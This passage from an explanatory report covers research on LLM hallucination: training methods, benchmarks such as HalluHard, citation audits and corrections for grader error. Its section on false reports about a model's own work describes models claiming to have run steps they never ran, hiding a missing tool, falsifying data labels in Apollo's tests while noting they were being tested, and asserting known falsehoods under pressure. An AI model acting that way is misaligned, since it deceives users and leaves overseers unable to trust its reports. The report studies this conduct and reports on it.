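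| Ordinary GRPO | 22.7% | 38.7 |
| FaithRL | 20.2% | 62.3 |

FaithRL removed about 40% of the unfaithful answers and also raised accuracy. Ordinary GRPO made answers almost as faithful, but less accurate than before training. A sentence can be faithful to a passage without answering the question, so a lower rate of unfaithful answers doesn't guarantee that users get what they asked for.

Without FaithRL, the 7-billion-parameter version of the same DeepSeek model gave unfaithful answers about 14% of the time, less often than the small version did after FaithRL. A developer who can afford the larger model would gain more from switching to it than from training the small one this way, and could also train the larger model with FaithRL.

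HHEM comes from Vectara, which also uses its checkers to run a public leaderboard for summaries. Models summarise a fixed set of articles using only the supplied text, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries containing something the article does not support. On the original set of mostly short articles, the best models reached rates of one or two percent. In November 2025 Vectara switched to longer and more difficult texts, and several well-known reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, exceeded 10%. The rates were higher because the articles were harder, not because the models had become worse at summarising.

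### Legal research tools

Law was an early test of whether retrieval works in a commercial product. Lawyers had already filed court documents that cited invented cases, and vendors promoted tools that search a legal database as the solution. Magesh, Surani and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, tested three such tools on just over 200 questions in 2024 and published the results in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025). They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was false or if it cited a source for a claim the source did not support.

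Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33%. All three did better than GPT-4 without a legal database, which hallucinated on 43%.

Two tools that give wrong answers to the same share of questions could still differ greatly in usefulness. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately. Practical Law gave an incomplete answer or none to over 60%, so it answered at most 23% accurately. Its full answers were wrong at least four times in ten, compared with about one in five for Lexis+ AI.

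The errors included all three kinds of failure. Legal search is hard because a case can match the words of a question but come from the wrong court or no longer be good law. One tool relied on a real case to describe the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions as current, although the Supreme Court had overruled the test in 2022. Another tool, asked why Justice Ginsburg dissented in the case that legalised same-sex marriage, did not point out that she had voted with the majority.

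These results are out of date because the vendors have since changed both the tools and their models. They also can't be used to isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because the tools differed in their documents and search systems as well as their models. But they showed early on that linking to a real case is much easier than describing it correctly.

### HalluHard

HalluHard, a benchmark from February 2026, measures these two abilities separately. It has 950 opening questions on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and the user asks two follow-up questions after each one. Except on programming questions, the model must cite a source in the text for each factual claim.

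For the three subjects with citations, the researchers used 100 opening questions each and picked five claims at random from every reply, giving up to 1,500 claims per subject and model. An automated judge then searched the web for the cited source, repeating the search if necessary, opened the full text (including PDF files) and checked whether the source supported the claim. Taking the same number of claims from every reply limited the cost and stopped long answers from dominating the result.

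Programming answers need a different method because a function that looks invented may be defined elsewhere in the same reply. The judge, GPT-5-mini with web search, therefore reads the whole reply and marks it as hallucinated if any installation step, import or function call is wrong. This check covered all 200 programming conversations, or 600 replies per model.

| Model | Legal cases | Research | Medical guidelines | Programming | Average |
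|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 77.3% | 96.9% | 95.3% | 71.0% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5 | 52.8% | 91.1% | 92.8% | 50.3% | 71.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 84.1% | 85.9% | 31.7% | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same, with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| The same, with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

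The lowest average failure rate was 30.2%, for Opus 4.5 with web search. The average combines the share of claims that failed in three subjects with the share of whole replies that failed in programming, so it is useful for ranking models but is not a failure rate for either claims or replies. The rates are high partly by design. The questions ask for detailed claims about obscure material, and even a true claim fails if its citation does not support it.

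Search helped most with research and medicine. With search, GPT-5.2's legal answers were slightly worse, by two points, and Opus 4.5 did slightly worse at programming.

For research questions, the researchers also recorded why each claim failed. A reference error means that the cited source does not exist. A content error means that the source does not support the claim. Web search cut Opus 4.5's reference errors from 38.6% to 7.0% of claims, and its content errors from 83.9% to 29.5%. The model was the same with and without search, so the improvement is not evidence for RAFT or any other training method.

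The two error rates overlap because a source that doesn't exist can't support a claim. Subtracting the reference error rate from the overall rate gives the share of claims that cite a real source but misreport it. This works only if all the published rates cover the same claims.

| Model, research questions | Reference errors | Content errors | All failed claims | Real source, misreported | Misreported, as a share of failed claims |
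|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% | 75.3% | 47.2% | 63% |
| The same, with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 52.6% | 46.2% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 84.0% | 45.4% | 54% |
| The same, with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 29.6% | 22.6% | 76% |

Search removed most of GPT-5.2's invented sources but barely changed how often it misreported sources. For Opus 4.5, search also halved misreporting. Part of this difference may come from the sources each model chose. Opus 4.5 cited many more encyclopedias, while GPT-5.2 more often cited research papers, whose details are harder to check. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from their search results. A model that has seen only a paper's title and abstract may be guessing about the rest, in which case better reading tools would help more than better training.

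The researchers suggest a similar explanation for the models without search. A paper's title appears on many web pages, but its detailed findings may appear only in the paper. This fits Kalai and Vempala's argument about facts seen only once.

#### Later turns and longer reasoning

In the three subjects with citations, error rates rose as the conversation went on. The model's earlier replies are part of the input for each new one, so earlier mistakes can lead to later ones. Depending on the model, 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in the first reply reappeared later. A test with only one question per conversation would miss these errors. In programming, the rate fell from turn to turn, probably because users start with a broad request and then ask about one function or one bug, which leaves the model less to invent.

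More reasoning did not reliably lower the failure rate. On legal cases, GPT-5.2 failed on 46.4% of claims without reasoning, 28.8% with a little, 33.5% with a medium amount and 25.7% with the most. Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% across all settings. Both models gave more references when they reasoned more (Opus went from 734 distinct references to 1,073), and each additional reference could also be wrong. DeepSeek's reasoning and non-reasoning models had nearly the same average failure rate, about 76%.

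A smaller experiment tested when models abstain, using 350 short questions about works of art and research papers. Some of these works did not exist, and others were real but obscure. Models often declined to answer about the invented works and were more likely to make things up about the obscure ones. Obscure works may appear in the training data just enough to lead a model to guess. A model can therefore pass a test that uses fictitious papers and still misdescribe real ones.

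### From invented sources to misreported ones

In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and tried to find every work it cited. They found that 55% of the citations from GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, were fake. In *The shelf life of LLM findings* (2026), Queen and Zou repeated the test on newer models, using Walters and Wilder's prompts. Fake citations were rare in the replies from Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, though some other models still produced them.

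This was one of 50 widely cited findings that the two Stanford researchers retested on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend over the models' release dates and compared the strength of the effect at the end of September 2026 with the original. They call a finding expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remains. Twenty-two findings had expired, 17 had weakened, eight had persisted and three had strengthened.

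Fake citations are among the expired findings. If the effect is the share of citations that are fake, the cutoff of a fifth of the original 55% is 11%, so a rate of one in ten would also count as expired. The result for the two named models is more informative than the label. Hallucinations in specialised subjects and invented software package names have only weakened, so the models still make things up. The analysis appeared in a blog post without peer review, according to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which summarises a report in *Nature*.

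Invented references in published papers have become more common. Topaz and his team checked 97.1 million references in biomedical papers and found 4,046 whose titles did not appear in any of four large databases, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. The rate rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 57 in early 2026. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026), which covers preprints as well as journal articles, conservatively estimates that there were 146,932 invented citations in 2025 alone.

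Both trends can be real. If models invent a tenth as many references per paper but people use them for twenty times as many papers, the number of invented references doubles. Many authors also use older or cheaper models. The Decoder gives 100 to 200 days as the typical publication delay in biomedicine, so papers from early 2026 mostly reflect the tools of 2025. The audits are therefore poor evidence of how often the newest models invent references, and tests of those models don't reliably show how many invented references are in journals.

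In the HalluHard results, misreported sources make up a larger share of the failures with search than without it, but they did not become more frequent in either model. Their share grew mainly because the invented sources have gone. Some individual errors may have changed from one kind to the other, for example when a model attaches a real paper to a claim for which it would previously have invented one, but the totals don't show how often this happens. Determining whether misreporting has since declined as well would require comparable figures for the models of late 2026.

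The change makes checking harder for readers. A search for the title exposes an invented paper within seconds, and software can do this for millions of references. But someone has to open a real paper and find the relevant passage to tell whether it has been misreported. Topaz's audit looked only for missing titles, so it would not have caught a real paper cited for a claim it doesn't contain.

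## Whether the gains carry over to other topics, languages and tasks

Developers train and test a model on a limited set of questions, but users can ask it anything. Researchers call this difference distribution shift. A model that has learned to write accurate biographies may be no more reliable than before on medical questions, or on questions about the same people in Korean. In published tests, the gains are usually smaller on questions that don't resemble the training data, and some models get worse on them.

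### New people, same subject

Tian and colleagues report better accuracy on "held-out topics", meaning individual people or medical conditions that they kept out of training. They trained one model on biographies of 296 people and tested it on 59 others. They trained another on questions about 150 medical conditions and tested it on 50 others. The models therefore did more than memorise facts about the people and conditions in their training data. But each model was tested only on the kind of question it had trained on, so the results don't show whether training on biographies makes a model more accurate about medical conditions.

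The method reduced unsupported claims less on medical questions than on biographies, even when the model was trained on medical questions. With Wikipedia as the reference, it cut Llama-2's rate of unsupported claims by 65% on biographies and by 41% on medical questions. Llama-1's rate fell from 43% to 19% on biographies, but only from 37% to 29% on medical questions. The amount of training data does not explain the difference. The biographies gave up to 13,320 preference pairs (from ten biographies of each of 296 people), and the medical questions gave up to 13,500 (from six answers to each of 900 questions). A model trained only on biographies would probably improve even less on the medical questions.

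How much carries over depends on what the model has learned. Learning to leave out doubtful details could help with any subject, but learning that exact dates in biographies are risky would help only with biographies. Some of the change was in style, as GPT-4 judged the trained Llama-1 less conversational than the original on 31 of 40 questions. A plainer style may carry over easily without making the claims true.

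A direct test would run the biography model on the medical questions and the medical model on the biographies. Chen and colleagues came closer to this in the ACPO experiments, where they trained models on prompts covering 38 topics and tested them on biographies. The error rate fell by about ten percentage points for Phi-3-mini but only two for Llama-3.

### Preference training on other benchmarks

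Chaduvula and colleagues tested F-DPO on prompts from the same source as its training data and on outside benchmarks. The table compares results on those prompts with results on AlpacaEval, one of the outside benchmarks. Each figure is the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factual accuracy.

| Model | Held-out prompts, before | Held-out prompts, after | AlpacaEval, before | AlpacaEval, after |
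|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 8.2% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 25.8% | 15.4% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 30.0% | 11.0% | 9.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 6.8% | 2.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 11.6% | 4.4% | 4.5% |

Averaged over the seven models, the rate fell by 47% on the familiar held-out prompts, from 22.0% to 11.6%, and by 10% on the unfamiliar AlpacaEval prompts, from 3.5% to 3.1%. The same grader scored both sets, so the difference must come from the prompts.

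A model's improvement on the held-out prompts did not reliably predict its improvement on AlpacaEval. Qwen3-8B improved most on the held-out prompts but also had the largest increase in errors on AlpacaEval. Gemma-2-9B barely improved on the held-out prompts but halved its error rate on AlpacaEval. Most of the AlpacaEval changes are small enough to be noise. Even Llama-3.2-1B's improvement was only about 16 answers.

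Qwen3-8B's improvement did not carry over to AlpacaEval, apparently because F-DPO fixed a weakness that AlpacaEval rarely exposes. Before training, GPT-4o-mini rated the helpfulness of 49% of the model's answers to the held-out prompts as inadequate, but only 4% of its answers on AlpacaEval. After training, the share of inadequate answers fell to 12% on the held-out prompts and rose to 6% on AlpacaEval.

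F-DPO looks better when compared with standard DPO, which raised the average error rate on AlpacaEval from 3.5% to 4.5%. The factuality labels may therefore help a developer who already plans to use preference training, mainly by preventing some of the errors it would add.

The other outside benchmark was TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. Chaduvula and colleagues tested only one model, Qwen2.5-14B, on 500 of the questions. In the version below, the model has to give the one correct answer a higher probability than any of the wrong ones.

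| Training | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 50.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 37.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on factual answers | 39.3% |
| Standard DPO | 47.2% |
| F-DPO | 58.5% |
| Fine-tuning on factual answers, then F-DPO | 56.1% |

F-DPO raised the score by 8.5 percentage points, which the abstract reports as 17% because it divides by the original score. Supervised fine-tuning did much worse. Even training on factually correct answers lowered the score by almost 11 points, so learning to imitate true statements did not help the model recognise them elsewhere.

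Choosing between prepared answers is easier than writing one, and these multiple-choice scores don't show how many false claims the model makes in its own words. For written answers, Chaduvula and colleagues measure only how closely the wording matches reference answers. F-DPO slightly lowered that overlap, which they attribute to shorter, more cautious answers. The results also probably contain a mistake, because two of the three multiple-choice measures have identical values for every training method.

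Training that doesn't target factuality can also raise a model's TruthfulQA score. In the experiments that rewarded individual reasoning steps, most of the gain on this test came from ordinary GRPO.

### Obscure facts

Models make the most errors about obscure people. Tian and colleagues chose well-known people for both training and testing, so their results do not show whether the training reduces those errors.

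Anthropic tested obscure facts in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model than Mythos 5. One test, 100Q-Hard, is an internal set of difficult, human-written questions. The model had no search tools, and a grader marked each answer correct, incorrect or uncertain. The card presents the results in charts, so the figures here come from *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial web summary. Of Mythos Preview's answers, 60.1% were correct and 12.9% were uncertain, which leaves 27.0% incorrect. Claude Opus 4.6 answered about 41% correctly.

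The new model had learned many more facts but was still poor at recognising what it didn't know. It failed to answer about 40 of every 100 questions correctly and admitted uncertainty on only 13 of those 40. HalluHard found a related weakness with real but obscure works.

### Events after the training data ends

Events can make a model's answer wrong without lowering the model's confidence in it. In the *HalluLens* example, the model still names Tokyo as the latest Olympic host after the Paris Games. Training that relies on the model's uncertainty would not prevent this. Consistency scoring would give Tokyo the highest score if the model repeated it every time. Before the Paris Games, R-Tuning would have put the question in the "certain" set and trained the model to express certainty.

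RAFT can have the same problem, because it trains the model to memorise some answers. If a company changes its parental leave policy after training, the memorised answer will be out of date.

Neither Tian and colleagues nor Chaduvula and colleagues report a separate error rate for facts that changed after the model's training data ended, and the F-DPO paper explicitly excludes correctness over time from its definition of hallucination. A good test would mix questions whose answers have changed since the training data ended with similar questions whose answers have not, and count how often the model gives the old answer and how often it warns that its information may be out of date. The questions with unchanged answers are needed to detect needless caution, because a model that added the warning to every answer would do well on the others.

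### Other languages

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) estimated hallucination rates in 30 languages for 11 open models with up to 9 billion parameters. GPT-4 wrote about 51,000 questions from Wikipedia articles, and the models answered in the language of each article. A detector, also a language model, then compared each answer with the article and marked the hallucinated tokens (words or pieces of words).

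The detector makes mistakes, so the researchers corrected its count:

hallucination rate = (*P* × marked tokens) / (*R* × all tokens)

*P* is the share of marked tokens that are hallucinated, and *R* is the share of hallucinated tokens that the detector marks. Suppose the detector marks 1,000 of 10,000 tokens, with *P* at 0.7 and *R* at 0.8. About 700 of the marked tokens are hallucinated. These are 80% of all the hallucinated tokens, so the total is about 875 and the rate is about 8.75%.

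The models' average hallucination rates across the languages ranged from about 7% to 12% of tokens. Sindhi, which has only about 18,000 Wikipedia articles, had the lowest rate of any language at 5.8%, and Hebrew had the highest at 16.8%. The researchers found no correlation between a language's rate and how much text it has online. Models wrote longer answers in the languages they handled better, so those answers had more hallucinated tokens in total but not a larger share.

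It would be surprising if models were really most reliable in Sindhi, and the evidence for the less common languages is weak. People labelled errors in only five languages (Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish), all of which have plenty of text online. For the other 25, the estimates of *P* and *R* rely on errors that GPT-4 inserted on purpose. In the five languages with both kinds of label, the resulting hallucination rates correlated at 0.83. This is reassuring for those five but does not confirm the Sindhi figure. Each language also had its own set of articles, so some of the variation may come from the subjects rather than the language.

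Models that officially support more languages hallucinated more, with a correlation of 0.88, but the comparison covered only a few model families, which differ in many other ways. Small models also hallucinated more on average than larger ones, and the gap was wider in families that support many languages.

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues measured how often finished models hallucinate, but did not test how any training method changed that rate. Still, their results suggest that an English error rate may not apply to other languages, and that the rate may not always be higher in languages with less training text.

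ECLeKTic, a Google test that Anthropic used for Mythos Preview, measures whether a model can use knowledge it learned in one language to answer questions in another. The questions come from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages when Google built the set. Each question is translated into the other 11, so a model may have to answer a question in Korean about something it could have read only in Hebrew.

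According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Mythos Preview gave wrong answers to 12.1% of these questions and was unsure about 55.2%, so it answered 32.7% correctly. The table compares this with its results on 100Q-Hard. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Test | Right | Wrong | Unsure | Wrong, as a share of answers given | Unsure, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
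|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100Q-Hard | 60.1% | 27.0% | 12.9% | 31% | 32% |
| ECLeKTic | 32.7% | 12.1% | 55.2% | 27% | 82% |

The model gave far fewer correct answers on ECLeKTic but made fewer than half as many errors, because it usually declined to answer. The answers it did give were about as reliable on both tests. At least for this model, caution extends to languages other than English.

The two sets contain different questions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of language. A model may more easily detect that it lacks the answer to a question about a small town's history than to one about a detail of a famous battle. Testing the model before and after its honesty training, with the same questions in each language, would show whether training in one language made it more cautious in others.

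### False premises and unanswerable questions

Abstention training can carry over to new subjects. Most of the models that Shi and colleagues trained on unsolvable mathematics problems also learned to refuse unanswerable factual questions, though they may have refused answerable ones too.

Changing the prompt can undo the training even when the questions stay the same. This happened in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* when the researchers removed the instruction to say "I don't know". A refusal rate measured with such an instruction may therefore not predict how often the model refuses when users ask without one.

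To test Mythos Preview, Anthropic invented concepts, theories and pieces of research. It asked the model directly whether each one existed, and also asked indirectly, taking its existence for granted, for example by asking how people typically apply it. Anthropic counted the model as dishonest if it said the invention didn't exist when asked directly but answered the indirect question as if it did.

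By this measure, Mythos Preview was honest 80.0% of the time, Opus 4.6 76.0% and the smaller Haiku 4.5 56.7%. (The chart's caption calls these dishonesty rates, which contradicts the text's description of Mythos Preview as the model most likely to push back.) The best of these models still failed in a fifth of cases, on a test that Anthropic had made harder because an earlier version had become too easy.

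This definition of dishonesty does not cover every false answer. A model that describes the invented theory as real both times gives the user a false answer, but it is consistent and so not dishonest in this sense. The test mainly shows whether a model uses its knowledge when a question steers it toward a different answer.

### New errors in place of old ones

Training can replace one false statement with another. Tian and colleagues show biographies of the film director Greta Gerwig that a model wrote before and after factuality training. The first says she was nominated for a Tony for directing the film *Lady Bird*, although the Tonys are theatre awards. The second omits this claim but says she was nominated for the Oscar for best actress for the same film, in which she did not appear. In their other example, training corrected the model's answer for the birthplace of the businessman Mukesh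 Ambani from Mumbai to Aden.

In conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, OpenAI measures how often a new reply contains any error and how often it repeats the error the user reported. If a model merely replaced old errors with new ones, the rate of repeated errors would fall but the overall error rate would not. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both measures. The comparison somewhat favours newer models, because earlier models had made mistakes in these conversations.

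### False reports about the model's own work

An assistant that can run programs and search the web can also make false statements about what it has done, such as saying it ran a test when it didn't or describing a file it never opened. None of the factual benchmarks above would detect this, because the claims are about the model's own actions, not the outside world.

OpenAI tested Astra and Sol for such reports in two ways. In the first, it gave the models coding tasks and counted misleading statements in the final reply, such as false claims to have completed a step, checked the result or left work running in the background. In the second, it gave them a task that would normally require a web search, made the search tool unavailable and counted how often the reply failed to mention that the tool was missing. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol gave misleading reports about four times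 as often as Astra and failed to mention the missing search tool about ten times as often.

These are large improvements, but ratios don't show how often failures still occur. The ratio would be the same if Sol and Astra had failed on 40% and 10% of the coding tasks or on 4% and 1%. OpenAI also chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and left out the standard instructions that discourage it in its products. It does not expect the rates to match those in ordinary use. Astra is also being compared with a model that did poorly on honesty. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi concluded from Sol's system card that the model had "a lying problem".

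The difference was smaller on tasks that OpenAI had not selected to cause trouble. OpenAI replayed about 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff and had each model write the final turn. An automated monitor flagged minor misbehaviour, which includes overstating confidence and claiming success too readily, in 13.6% of Astra's tasks and 19.5% of Sol's. Astra's rate was therefore 30% lower, compared with 75% and 90% lower on the two tests above. The comparison is rough because the flags also cover misbehaviour unrelated to false reports.

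Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, gave both models a simulated research task. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and Sol in 36 of 100. When asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims or withheld a correction. Astra also often wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested, including in 51% of samples at the highest setting. Apollo therefore treats the low rates as weak evidence of how Astra would behave elsewhere.

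OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to changes throughout training, from what the pre-training data contained to how answers were graded in reinforcement learning. The results therefore cannot show that a factuality reward alone would make a model more truthful about its own work.

Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview suggest that these kinds of honesty are partly separate. One test used 500 prompts that asked the model to run code, read a file or query a database without the tool it needed. Earlier models often made up the tool's output as if it had run. Another test used 500 prompts that lacked essential context, such as an attachment. The table gives failure rates for the first test and two others. The MASK benchmark measures whether a model under pressure will state something it believes to be false.

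| Test | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing tools | 38.2% | 74.0% | 15.2% |
| False premises | 43.3% | 24.0% | 20.0% |
| Pressure to lie (MASK) | 4.6% | 9.7% | 4.6% |

Opus 4.6 did much better than Haiku 4.5 on false premises but worse on missing tools and MASK. Its result for missing tools is artificially bad because Anthropic had selected prompts on which Opus 4.6 tended to hallucinate. That selection did not affect MASK, where Opus 4.6 also did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.5. When context was missing, Mythos Preview invented it 6.2% of the time, compared with 19.2% for Sonnet 4.6, the next best model.

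Mythos 5.1, a later model in the series, reports its own work more accurately than earlier models, but Anthropic found it less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. When a system prompt tells it to assert something it knows to be false, it complies more often if it judges the harm to be low.

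## How graders and sample sizes distort a measured rate

Most published error rates come from an automatic grader that checks a sample of answers. When a model gets only a few percent of its claims wrong, the grader's mistakes can outnumber the model's. Training can also change which errors a model makes, so a grader may be less accurate after training than before. And a few hundred answers are too few to measure a low rate precisely.

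### Where automatic checkers go wrong

FActScore, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) and VeriScore are automatic checkers commonly used in research on long answers. Each splits an answer into claims, selects which ones to check, looks for evidence and judges the selected claims against it.

| Checker | What it checks | Where it looks |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Every atomic fact | Five passages from the subject's Wikipedia page |
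| SAFE | Facts that are relevant to the prompt, reworded to make sense alone | Web search |
| VeriScore | Only claims that evidence could settle | Web search |

Errors in the measured rate begin when a text is split into facts. In Min and colleagues' study, a language model split the biographies, and experts then had to divide its facts further in 18% of cases and merge them in 34%. How the text is split changes the denominator of the error rate. For example, one sentence named three television programmes in which Ylona Garcia had supposedly appeared, and Wikipedia did not support two of them, an error rate of 67%. But the sentence was split into eight atomic facts, including "ASAP is a TV show", and only two were marked unsupported, a rate of 25%.

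Splitting responses into claims is also unstable. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), Amatya, Setty and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same responses and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. *EAVer* (2026), which introduces a newer checker, scores the splitting separately from the verdicts and deducts points for missed claims and for splitting too finely.

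The checkers also differ in which claims they count. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) explains that VeriScore leaves out opinions, metaphors and hypothetical statements. But VeriScore gives credit for true claims that are irrelevant to the question. When Amatya and colleagues removed irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4–7 percentage points on biographies and 11–15 points on general factual requests. The true drop is probably smaller, because human annotators agreed with only 55% of the removals. SAFE has a relevance filter, but VeriScore's developers argue that the filter discards many claims worth checking.

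Some answers contain no checkable claims. A model that Amatya and colleagues trained with a method called FAITH often replied with a single word. On the general requests, its precision was 10% if answers without claims scored zero, and 78% if they were left out.

VeriScore's combined score also depends on *K*, the number of correct claims an answer is expected to contain. The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and *Only Say What You Know* gives recall as the number of supported claims divided by *K*, up to a maximum of 1. An answer with 12 supported claims out of 27 scores 0.51 if *K* is 20 and 0.42 if *K* is 30. Researchers often set *K* to the median number of claims among the models they compare, so adding a model that makes many claims can raise *K* and lower every other model's score. Amatya and colleagues saw scores for identical responses change by more than 0.1 for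 this reason.

Missing evidence causes most of FActScore's wrong verdicts. Min and colleagues examined 30 mistakes by one of their best checkers and found that in 70% of them, the retrieved passages neither supported nor contradicted the claim. A checker may have to read the whole page, for example, to establish that an actor did not appear in a film. Wikipedia also has gaps. Of 30 facts about obscure people that it did not support, three had support elsewhere on the web.

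Web search has broader coverage, but the short extracts it returns may not contain enough information to settle a claim. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), the FaStFact checker collects longer passages from each document for this reason. When Amatya and colleagues rechecked biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web, precision fell by about 20 points and the ranking of the models changed.

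A checker can misjudge a claim even when it has the right passage. Wikipedia describes the architect Samuel Oboh as Canadian, but several of Min and colleagues' checkers accepted the claim that he is Nigerian, apparently because of his name. Graders can also mislabel short answers. In Amatya and colleagues' tests on TruthfulQA, replacing GPT-4o with another grader changed up to a third of the labels.

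### Agreement with people

Amatya and colleagues ran the most recent audit of VeriScore. Two of them independently labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. The two agreed on 78% of the claims, and VeriScore matched their consensus on 84%.

Where the two people agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so published error rates that rely on it are probably too high. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, VeriScore rejected about 32% of the trained model's claims. If the audit's figures held there, then of every 100 claims, about 21 of the 32 rejected and 2 of the 68 accepted would be unsupported, for a true rate of about 23%. This is a rough estimate from a small audit, and it ignores the claims on which the two people disagreed.

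*MAD-Fact* (2025) cites 72% agreement between the SAFE checker and human annotators. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right in 76, so low agreement with people does not always mean the checker is wrong.

FActScore reports an error of less than 2%, but this is the error in a system's average score, not the share of wrong verdicts. If a checker wrongly accepts ten claims and wrongly rejects ten others, the average is exactly right. Errors can cancel out this way for one system but not for another. One checker came within 0.4 points of the human score for ChatGPT but scored PerplexityAI, which has web search, 9.9 points too low.

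### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Two numbers describe how accurate a grader is. Sensitivity is the share of unsupported claims that it flags, and specificity is the share of supported claims that it passes. The flags include unsupported claims that the grader caught and supported claims that it flagged by mistake:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

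Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

observed rate = (1 − specificity) + true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

and therefore

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models used as graders. (That paper estimates the share of correct answers instead of errors, which swaps the meanings of sensitivity and specificity.)

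Suppose a grader flags 5% of a model's claims, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%. The true rate is

(0.05 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.77 ≈ 2.6%

Out of 1,000 claims, 26 are unsupported, and the grader flags 21 of them. It also flags 29 of the 974 supported claims, so more than half of its 50 flags are false alarms.

Now suppose the errors left after training are harder to spot, and sensitivity falls to 40%. The same observed rate of 5% then implies a true rate of 0.02 / 0.37, or 5.4%. This is twice as high as in the previous case, but the difference isn't visible in the grader's output.

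More accurate models may be harder to grade. When two people checked the same biographies for Min and colleagues, they agreed on 96% of the facts from InstructGPT, the least accurate system, but only 88% of those from PerplexityAI, the most accurate. The best automatic checker's score for finding unsupported facts was 87.5 out of 100 on InstructGPT and 65.8 on PerplexityAI. Part of this drop would occur even if the checker were equally good on both systems, because false alarms make up a larger share of the facts it flags when real errors are rarer.

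The table shows what a grader with 97% specificity would report at different true rates.

| True rate | Observed, 80% sensitivity | Observed, 40% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 33.8% | 17.8% |
| 10% | 10.7% | 6.7% |
| 1% | 3.8% | 3.4% |
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |

When the true rate of unsupported claims is high, most flags are real errors, and the main risk is that the grader misses some. When the true rate is low, nearly all claims are supported, so even a small false-alarm rate can produce more false flags than correct ones. The measured rate can then understate progress. Suppose a grader catches 80% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 3% of supported ones. If training cut the true rate from 10% to 1%, a 90% drop, the measured rate would fall by only about 65%.

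The correction is also least reliable at low rates, because researchers have to estimate specificity from a limited number of human labels. In the 5% example, a specificity of 95% would make the corrected rate zero, and a specificity of 99% would make it 5.1%. Telling these two specificities apart takes many labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction on a model that judged whether pairs of review comments were similar. People had labelled 94 pairs as dissimilar, and the model got 91 of them right, a specificity of 96.8%. With so few pairs, the true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from about 91% to 99%.

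That paper also had to assume that the grader was equally accurate on all 65,704 pairs it later judged. The assumption is riskier when researchers compare two models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested it on biology questions answered by Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw verdicts of one grader, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same sensitivity and specificity widened that gap to 33 points.

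The grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Fiedler measures a grader's quality by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. The grader scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. Since this quantity is the denominator of the correction, a small value magnifies any error in the numerator. The grader's accuracy may also change after a model is trained, so a careful study would measure it both before and after training.

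### Correcting with precision and recall

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues corrected their multilingual rates differently, by multiplying the observed rate by the detector's precision (the share of its flags that are right) and dividing the result by its recall (another name for sensitivity).

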